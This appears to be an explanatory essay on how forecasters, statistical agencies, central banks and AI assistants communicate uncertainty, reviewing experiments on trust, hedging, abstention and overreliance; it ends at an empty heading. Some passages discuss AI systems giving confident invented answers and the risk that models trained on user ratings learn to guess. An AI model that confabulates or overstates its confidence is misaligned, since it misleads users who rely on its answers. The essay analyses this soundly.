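Intelligence analysts were reluctant to give numbers, whereas economists give them readily but often don't say how far off they could be. In March 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost, projected that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the true figure depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to an untested law.

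### Exact figures for uncertain things

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses this estimate as an example in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). The title refers to predictions and statistics that analysts present as exact although the evidence can't support such precision. The office knew that its estimate was uncertain. It declined to give annual figures for the years after 2019 because the uncertainties were too great, and offered only a broad range for the following decade. But its figures for the earlier years must have been uncertain too.

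Official statistics about the past can be just as uncertain. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It revised the figure to 6.2% a month later and to 8.9% by July 2011. Congress passed its stimulus package between the first two estimates, when the recession looked much milder than it was. The bureau publishes the average size of its past revisions, but in the notes rather than beside the headline figure.

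Manski calls this kind of uncertainty transitory because later data reduce it. Other kinds are permanent: if many households refuse to tell a survey what they earn, no revision will recover their answers. The margin of error that a statistical agency publishes for average income usually covers only the chance involved in which households it sampled, not the possibility that those who refused earn more or less than the rest.

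### Why analysts give one number

Manski often heard that policymakers don't want ranges or can't cope with them. Economists tell a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an adviser offering him a range of forecasts that ranges are for cattle. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive a range. Manski replies that people deal with uncertainty all the time, and that surveys since the early 1990s have found ordinary people willing and able to give probabilities for events in their own lives, such as losing a job. His reply is better evidence that readers can understand a range than that they want one.

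The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who had helped to check the error bars on physical constants, discusses similar worries in Issues in Science and Technology. Many people fail numeracy tests, but those tests mostly involve abstract calculations, without the context that gives people a feel for a number. Readers also don't need to be experts to grasp a statement like "we have little experience with the effects of large wind farms on a developing country's grid". Some experts instead worry that the uncertainty is too obvious to mention. Fischhoff attributes this to the common tendency to overestimate how much other people already know, and advises experts to ask a few outsiders to paraphrase a draft.

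Another defence of single numbers is that decisions require them. A legislature has to pass a bill or reject it, and a ministry has to order a specific quantity of vaccine. Manski argues in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020) that people can choose one action while acknowledging uncertainty, and that treating a best guess as certain can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a ministry thinks it equally likely that it will need 0.5, 1 or 1.5 million doses. Each dose costs £10, and each dose it is short costs society £100. Ordering the best guess of 1 million costs £10 million, plus a one-in-three chance of a £50 million shortage, or about £27 million on average. Ordering 1.5 million costs £15 million. An adviser who reports only "1 million" leaves out the range the ministry needs to see that the larger order is better.

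Analysts also fear that if they admit doubt, policymakers will listen to a rival who doesn't. Manski agrees that the incentive is real, but points out that when everyone follows it, policymakers can receive precise estimates that conflict. In the 1990s, two research groups gave the US government such estimates of the best way to reduce cocaine use. One favoured treating users and the other intercepting supplies. A committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy. He also warned the Congressional Budget Office that Congress would not take its figures at face value forever, and that it would do better to admit their uncertainty before some disgruntled group exposed it.

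That is a good argument for a whole profession to change, but an analyst who had to change first would find little reassurance in it. Fischhoff directs his remedy at employers, citing a National Research Council report that recommended having intelligence analysts routinely state probabilities precisely enough to be scored later. If employers reward accurate statements of uncertainty, a rival gains less by exaggerating. Explicit probabilities can also protect those who give them. Press coverage of bird flu, for example, left out the health experts' 10% estimate, so when no pandemic came, anyone who had understood them to mean 70% could accuse them of alarmism.

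Some experts worry more about their colleagues' reactions than their customers', since describing a field's weaknesses honestly can look like giving away its trade secrets. Others, Fischhoff writes, don't know how to state their uncertainty to a professional standard. He recommends giving them standard formats, such as asking for the value that the outcome has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

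Manski cited the Bank of England as evidence that a public body could publish its uncertainty. Since 1996 the Bank had shown its inflation forecasts as a fan chart, with a single line for past inflation that spreads into shaded bands for the years ahead. In recent versions, the Bank expected inflation to fall in the darkest band 30 times out of 100 and somewhere within the bands 90 times.

The Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set British interest rates, chose the most likely path, the width of the fan and how far it leaned to one side. To make it lean, the Bank joined halves of two bell curves at the most likely value. Suppose that value is 2%, and the standard deviation is 1 point for the lower half and 1.5 points for the upper. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, and the average of the possible outcomes is about 2.4%. The committee could therefore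 tell readers how much more likely it thought inflation was to be above its main forecast than below it.

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. Statistical models did better than the fan charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

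Financial markets had a strong reason to look at the middle of the fan. The Bank assumed in its forecast that interest rates would follow the path that markets implied. If forecast inflation two or three years ahead was below the 2% target, readers could infer that the committee thought this path too high. In *Central reservations* (2026), Taylor, a committee member, describes how the committee sometimes adjusted the forecast considerably to send the right signal. The central forecast was therefore partly a prediction and partly a message about policy, which made the probabilities around it harder to interpret.

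In July 2023, after inflation had passed 11% the previous autumn, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his report the following April, he said that the fan charts "should be eliminated", according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. He thought that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He preferred scenarios, in which the Bank works through what would happen if, for example, energy prices stayed high. Unlike a fan chart, a scenario can explain why inflation might be higher.

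The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Ben Bernanke's recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not communicated risks to the public effectively, but it left open whether scenarios could replace them.

The Bank of England has not dropped its fan charts so far. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep them "for now" but base them only on past forecast errors, and that the committee would describe the balance of risks in words. In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. According to Taylor, this had happened only once before in recent memory, at the start of the Covid pandemic. The Bank's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* brought back the central forecast and its fan charts, alongside a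 milder scenario and an adverse one.

The old chart showed both the size of the uncertainty and the balance of risks, whereas this compromise leaves the balance of risks to the text. In July the committee judged that strong inflationary pressure was a greater risk than weak pressure, but the fan charts were not designed to show this. Anyone who looks only at the charts will miss the warning, and even the text shows only which way the risks lean, not how far. The new fans are easier to defend because anyone can check them against past errors, but nobody can score a judgment that one risk is "greater than" another as they could score a 60% chance.

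Taylor, who stressed that these were his own views, thinks the fan chart deserves a better reputation. He concedes that the Bank mixed statistics about past errors with ad hoc judgements, and that the central forecast and the lean were sometimes wrong. But he argues that scenarios can't supply the missing probabilities. Readers may also assume that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely, even when the Bank doesn't mean that. As he puts it, "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", meaning that the forecast is no more certain without the chart.

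Events in 2026 support him on that point. In February the Bank forecast that inflation would fall to about 2% in April and stay near there. Inflation was 2.8% in April and 3.5% in September, and the November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast around 5% by the middle of 2027. Nobody could have blamed the Bank for failing to foresee the war, but readers who had taken 2% as a promise were more surprised than those who had noticed the range shown in the fan chart.

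The fan charts show that a format can be roughly correct and still have little effect on most of its readers. A chance of rain is one number about tomorrow, and it helps people with a decision of their own. A fan chart contains a different distribution for every quarter of the next three years, and it mainly concerns the level of interest rates, which the committee decides. Much of the public had no obvious use for it, but some specialists did. *Uncertain uncertainty*, a 2011 Bank of England speech, gives the example of a company that insures people against outliving their savings. The company could fail if death rates turn out unexpectedly low, so it needs to know how low they might go, which a central forecast doesn't show. Bernanke's complaint about public attention is therefore a stronger reason to give the public something simpler than to take the chart away from everyone.

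An AI assistant could serve both groups more easily than a printed report can. Someone who asks what inflation will be next year could get a short answer such as "probably between 2% and 5%", and an insurer could ask for the whole distribution.

### What a range does to trust

Many officials have feared that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and two colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). In five experiments, 5,780 participants read short news-style texts reporting figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration, global temperature and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal caveat. All participants then rated how uncertain the figure seemed, how much they trusted it, and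 how trustworthy its source was.

One text reported that unemployment in the United Kingdom had fallen by 116,000 in a year. Another version added a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Such a wide range makes this a severe test, because the true fall could have been almost twice the headline figure or close to zero. A verbal version gave the 116,000 and added only that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

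People rated the figures as less certain when a text mentioned uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly overall. Verbal caveats caused most of that fall, and numerical ranges reduced trust little or not at all. One of the experiments was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another tested readers on the BBC News website, so the result does not come only from paid volunteers answering online questionnaires.

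The experiments can't show why words did worse. A range tells readers how wrong the figure might be, and may suggest that someone has calculated it. A phrase like "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess the size of the error, and could sound evasive. Officials may find the verbal caveat more comfortable to write, but it seems to do them more harm. Many AI products carry a similar caveat, a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer and doesn't indicate how likely a mistake is. However, people may react differently to an AI assistant than to a statistics office.

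The officials' fear was therefore exaggerated, though not baseless, and the evidence gives it little support for numerical ranges. The comparison also favored exact figures, because participants rated their trust straight after reading, before any figure could turn out to be wrong. Someone who read in January 2009 that the American economy had shrunk at a rate of 3.8%, and later learned that the rate was 8.9%, might have trusted the bureau more if it had given a range at the start. But the range would have had to be very wide to include 8.9%. With a narrower one, the bureau would have had to explain why both its estimate and its range were wrong.

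## Whether people like answers that admit doubt

People who consult an adviser or an AI assistant usually want an answer to act on, so they might mind an admission of doubt much more than a newspaper reader minds a margin of error beside an unemployment figure. If they do, an assistant that reports its uncertainty by default will annoy its users, and its developer will be tempted to drop the practice.

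### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people and organisations do not want an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes this as the conventional view. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested it by separating advisers who sound unsure from advice that contains a probability or a range, since the two are easy to confuse.

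They ran 11 experiments with 4,806 participants. Typically, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, earned more if they were right, and got advice on each game from a different adviser. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but", and the advice itself was either flat ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game") or uncertain. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how competent and trustworthy the adviser seemed. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who makes population projections for local councils, quotes the results for each wording:

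| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but …" | Worse |
| "… will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am X% confident that …" | The same |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | No worse |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Better |

Participants were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice. When they had to choose, more than 80% picked an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who made definite predictions.

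People in these experiments disliked "probably", which is awkward for AI assistants because the word is one of the most natural hedges in English. They didn't object to "more likely to win", which means nearly the same thing. "Probably KVOS, about 60% sure" combines a wording that people disliked with one that they accepted, and the experiments don't show how people would react to the combination.

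Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran a second set of experiments, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, that measured what people did with a forecast instead of how they rated it. The 17,615 participants first made their own prediction, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 points, either alone or with a statement that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the adviser more when they saw the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies, which makes the result more relevant to AI than most research on advice.

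One explanation Gaertig and Simmons offer is that an interval helps people judge their own guess. For example, someone who had predicted 70 points learns from the interval that 70 is implausible and switches to the adviser's number. This would not help the many people who ask an assistant a factual question without a guess of their own.

Sport also favours uncertain advice, because everyone knows that nobody can be sure who will win. In slides for a talk, Rude (2023) predicted that experts who give ranges would seem more credible than those who give single figures if the outcome is random, but less credible if the answer is knowable. If that is right, people will be less forgiving of "60% sure" as an answer about which station showed a television programme, because someone could look it up. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Advisors Afford to Give Uncertain Advice?*, people also liked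 probabilities such as 73% or 85% better than ones close to 50%, so an assistant will get the least credit for answers near 50%.

### Advisers whose confidence people can check

An adviser who exaggerates their confidence may do well until someone finds out. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the stranger's whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident in their estimates and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, half of the advisers were right every time and half were wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each estimate.

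Participants later rated their adviser's credibility out of 5. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they had been confident and 3.67 if they had been hesitant. Inaccurate advisers scored higher if they had been hesitant (2.84) than if they had been confident (2.23). *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) had reported a similar result for witnesses, whose mistakes damaged their credibility more if they had been confident.

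In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned whether their adviser was right. They rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones, and on average moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. Whether the adviser was right made no difference.

Other participants could give up one of their prize-draw tickets to find out how accurate the adviser had been on a photograph. Among those with a hesitant adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisers were therefore less likely to have their mistakes discovered.

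Most users of an assistant are in the same position as these last two groups. They often never learn whether an answer was right, and checking takes time. Users penalize an assistant for false confidence only when they discover its errors, and a confident tone makes them less likely to check.

### When an assistant abstains

All of these advisers gave an answer, even if hesitantly. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI system gives no answer, in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They call this a refusal, but the system abstained because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons.

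In a February 2026 study, 599 American adults each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, including false ones the researchers had requested. One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. For the other four groups, the system declined to answer either two or four questions, with or without a reason. When it gave a reason, it said that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and also rated how accurate each answer seemed.

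Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with abstentions. The published averages imply satisfaction scores of roughly 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for invented ones, and 1.2 for abstentions without a reason. Participants rated the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they were not simply fooled by them.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements, and warn that models trained on people's ratings could learn to guess. On average, people rated the invented answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so they seem to have thought many of them could well be true. The result therefore doesn't show that they knowingly preferred falsehoods. Someone who thinks an answer has a fair chance of being right has good reason to prefer it to no answer, especially when a mistake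 has no consequences for them, as in this experiment.

Explanations helped only when abstentions were rare. Among people who saw two abstentions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with those responses from 1.23 to 1.91. Among people who saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Even 1.91 is far below the score for invented answers. Across all 18 responses, average satisfaction was 3.21 among people who saw two explained abstentions, slightly less than the 3.38 among people who saw none. The two low scores account for the whole difference, since satisfaction with the other answers did not change.

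Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a system's answers more when it sometimes admits ignorance. People rated the answers it did give as equally accurate whether or not it ever abstained. Those answers were in fact equally accurate, because the researchers had substituted abstentions for correct and invented answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were still false. An assistant that abstained mainly when it was likely to be wrong would give better answers the rest of the time, and regular users might come to notice. But its developer can't count on new users to assume this.

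Abstentions also did not lower people's opinion of the system as a whole. At the end of the session, the five groups rated it similarly for warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and were about equally willing to use it again. People can evidently dislike a response without thinking less of the system that produced it, at least over 18 questions.

Some participants were less tolerant of abstentions. Before the questions, everyone completed a short test of their *need for cognitive closure*, the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. They said how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. Those with a high need for closure rated the system that always answered 0.41 points above the ones that sometimes abstained, while other participants showed no clear preference. Participants with a high need for closure were also somewhat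 worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. If a developer removed abstentions to please these users, they would get more false answers and be less able than others to recognise them.

The kind of question probably matters as well. Backus and Little's (2018) theoretical model of expert advice starts from the fact that incompetent experts lack answers more often than competent ones, so an expert who admits ignorance looks less competent. In the model, the threat of fact-checking is never enough to make experts admit that they don't know, but honesty becomes more likely when the difficulty of the problem is also taken into account. Nahar and colleagues used general questions and left out obscure trivia, so participants could reasonably have expected a good assistant to know the answers. They might have been more forgiving if it had failed to answer an obscure question, such as which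 station first showed a Canadian television series.

### What a confidence label changes

An assistant can answer and attach a label instead of abstaining. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, tested several designs in June 2025 on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly.

Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the snake plant every day. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence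 regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants gave their first impressions, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

Confidence labels had a small effect on first impressions. People who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence label rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers in the same comparison also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. Correctness affected ratings no more than the label did, because most people could not tell from the screenshot whether the answer was right.

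Initial trust was highest for the simple confidence labels, slightly lower for source icons, and lowest for percentages, though these differences were small too. Often an indicator did no better than showing the answer alone. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

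Trust fell further on average after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident mistake more harshly because it breaks an expectation the label created, and that cautious labels may therefore be preferable. But the high-confidence labels had also given the chatbot a small initial advantage, so part of the larger fall may be the loss of that advantage. A developer who deliberately set confidence too low would also repeat the Weather Channel's error with its 20% forecasts of rain, and users would learn less from a warning that accompanied too many good answers.

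The experiment can't show much about the value of a calibrated label, because calibration is a property of many answers and each participant saw only one. Participants couldn't learn that this chatbot's "high confidence" label was uninformative, or that another chatbot's was very informative. We would expect the labels' effects to fade, as they did, because sensible users don't need a prediction of whether an answer is right once they know that it is. Outside the experiment, though, people rarely learn the correct answer a few minutes after asking a question.

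Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups with labels such as "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

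Weather forecasters had the same problem with "a 30% chance of rain", but the consequences could be worse here, because a person who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will skip a check they might otherwise have made. "About an 85% chance that this dose is correct" would be harder to misread that way.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but percentages produced the lowest initial trust in the experiment. Eight people are too few to support a strong conclusion from this contrast, and a format that makes people warier isn't necessarily worse. Still, the contrast is a reason not to choose a format by asking people which one they like.

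### Whether users would leave

Researchers at OpenAI have proposed that models answer only when their confidence passes a stated threshold. The main commercial objection is that users want confident answers to any question, as Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues in the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, and predicts that hallucinations will persist until the business incentives change. A report in the journal Science, quoted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, raises the possibility that users would look for answers elsewhere. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that AI companies could do more to limit false answers but prioritize speed and scale.

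The 30% figure is an estimate based on factual uncertainty, but people also use assistants for other tasks. An assistant seldom has to abstain when asked to shorten a letter, for example. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, half had used a chatbot for research or recommendations in the past month, 39% for writing or editing, and 35% for ideas.

For hard factual questions, though, Xing has a point. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model could make its errors rare only by withholding many right answers, and users would have good reason to resent that. The results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that users would also rate the model lower, and that explanations would help little once abstentions became frequent. The highest abstention rate in that experiment was 22%, so it didn't test a rate as high as the one in Xing's example.

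But Nahar and colleagues tested only abstentions, which give the user no answer, so we can't infer much from their results about how people would rate a calibrated hedge such as "KVOS, about 60% sure". The experiments on human advisers suggest that people would accept such a hedge fairly well if it states a probability and doesn't open with "I am not sure". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also cites experiments with AI suggesting that reliable expressions of uncertainty could increase trust and satisfaction.

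Users say they want to know when an assistant is unsure. In the survey, 79% considered this important for health questions, 77% for legal ones and 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. This is a good argument for having assistants state their uncertainty by default, since most people who would value this apparently don't ask.

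False confidence may drive users away too. One 17-year-old interviewee said that if a chatbot were highly confident and wrong, "I would probably not use AI again." But people often don't act as they predict, and about four in five of those surveyed were still using a chatbot after receiving false information from one in the past month.

None of these studies measured whether anyone stopped using an assistant. Participants answered questions for researchers in sessions that typically lasted about 17 minutes in one experiment and six in the other. They had no personal need for the answers and no rival product to switch to. Their ratings show people's immediate reactions to a response, which matter commercially. But over months of use, small irritations could add up, or users might come to appreciate an assistant whose doubts proved justified.

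A company could find out whether people like answers that admit doubt by giving randomly chosen users a version of its assistant that states its confidence, then comparing them with other users over several months. It would need to track how many people stayed, which questions they took elsewhere, and what they did after finding a mistake. It should also test hedges and abstentions separately, because if one version did both and users left over the abstentions, the company might wrongly blame the hedges.

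Even then, the company would learn only what happens when one assistant admits doubt and its competitors don't. Analysts who give policymakers a range face the same difficulty. If every major assistant reported its uncertainty, a user who disliked hearing it would have less reason to switch, but no company can test that alone. Loyalty also wouldn't show that users were better off, because people may happily stay with an assistant whose mistakes they never discover.

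## Whether stated confidence helps people decide

A hedge can irritate people and still prompt them to check a wrong answer. So to find out whether stated confidence helps, researchers have to record both how people rate answers and what they do with them.

The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting an assistant's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

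| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Ideally, users would check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. If a hedge reduces people's willingness to accept right and wrong answers equally, it only replaces overreliance with underreliance. That can still be an improvement if the assistant is often wrong and its users would do better without it.

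### "I'm not sure, but …" in medical search

In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most people would not know the answers or find them immediately with a search engine. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were right. Everyone could use other sources.

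For two of the groups, half of the AI answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were correct |
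|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with unhedged AI answers. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people were only about as accurate as those who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet themselves.

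Later papers summarise this result in opposite ways. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) says that the hedges did not improve accuracy, perhaps referring to a second comparison, between hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same people. The first-person group answered 75.7% of questions correctly with a hedge and 73.6% without one, which is not a significant difference. But both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. The hedges seem to have made people warier of all the system's answers, including the unhedged ones.

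Random hedges helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right three-quarters of the time, so almost any reason to rely on it less would have been useful. Kim and colleagues found that a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while one on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects stayed the same for a better assistant, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are imprecise, but a good assistant clearly shouldn't hedge at random.

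The hedges also prompted some checking. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 23% of answers without a hedge and 34% of answers with one. However, this group was less inclined to use the system again. Gaertig and Simmons had found that people disliked human advisers who began with "I am not sure, but", so users may also dislike the wording that helped most here.

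### How people read a plain answer

If an assistant says nothing about its confidence, people tend to assume it is confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent about the capitals of little-known countries. People saw only the opening words of the agent's reply, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

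People relied on answers with emphatic openings, such as "I'm certain it's", nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often. When an answer opened with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. So when an assistant leaves out its doubts by default, most people treat its answers as certain.

Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each. They saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round how they had done. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up instead. For the first group, Marvin's emphatic answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong. People learned this quickly and averaged 97% accuracy.

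The second group saw Marvin give five emphatic but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They averaged only 86% in the last 30 rounds, even though his wording was perfectly reliable by then. The third group saw five early answers that were hedged but right, and later recovered to 98%. Five confident mistakes did more lasting damage than five needless hedges, at least over 50 rounds.

The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. The first group's Marvin also separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, far better than real models do. So the 97% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of how people would do with a real assistant.

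In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

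The researchers could also read the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which the participants never saw. In an announcement from his university, UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps. The *calibration gap* is the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

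To see whether better wording could narrow the gaps, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps were smaller when they looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. People used to more accurate chatbots would guess too high, so the calibration gap may be smaller for everyday questions.

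All of these models are now old, but people's reading habits probably change more slowly than the models do. Those habits also depend on language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people a similar trivia task in English and in French, German or Japanese. They also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it answered emphatically. Multiplying the two rates estimates how often someone who sees an emphatic answer will rely on one that is wrong:

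| Language | People relied on emphatic answers | Emphatic answers that were wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

Weak expressions such as "I think" made up 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. The extra hedging may not have protected Japanese readers, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. Hedges warn readers less in languages where hedging is a normal part of speech.

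The last column shows that a developer can't translate an English hedge word for word and expect the same effect. Numbers may keep their meaning across languages better than words do, as they did in Budescu's experiments with climate reports in 17 languages. The column doesn't show that Japanese speakers accept more errors overall, since it covers only emphatic answers and GPT-4o gave fewer of those in Japanese.

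### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people still abstain when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong.

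In the first four experiments, people could ask for the AI's answer if they wanted it, and in the last it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table gives the share of questions they declined to answer:

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Without AI | With AI |
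|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI only 9.2%. Some people with AI must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

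Payment helped a little in the third experiment. Paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment, and their share of correct answers with AI rose from 11% to 16%. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. The researchers had expected payment to affect declining less when AI was available, but found no evidence of this.

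The mistakes would have been expensive at higher stakes. In the second experiment, the payment rule implies an average loss over six questions of about 38 cents for people with AI and about 8 cents for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and most people's experience of chatbots would have led them to expect better. Under the payment rule, answering made sense for anyone who thought the answer was more likely right than wrong. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of about 74 out of 100, so most of them probably thought so. Their main error was believing the advice, and an honest statement of doubt could have corrected that.

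The experiments did not compare confident advice with hedged advice, so they can't show whether such a statement would have brought back "I don't know". The questions were also unusually hard for this model. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, much of that change would be reasonable.

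### Why an informative signal can fail to help

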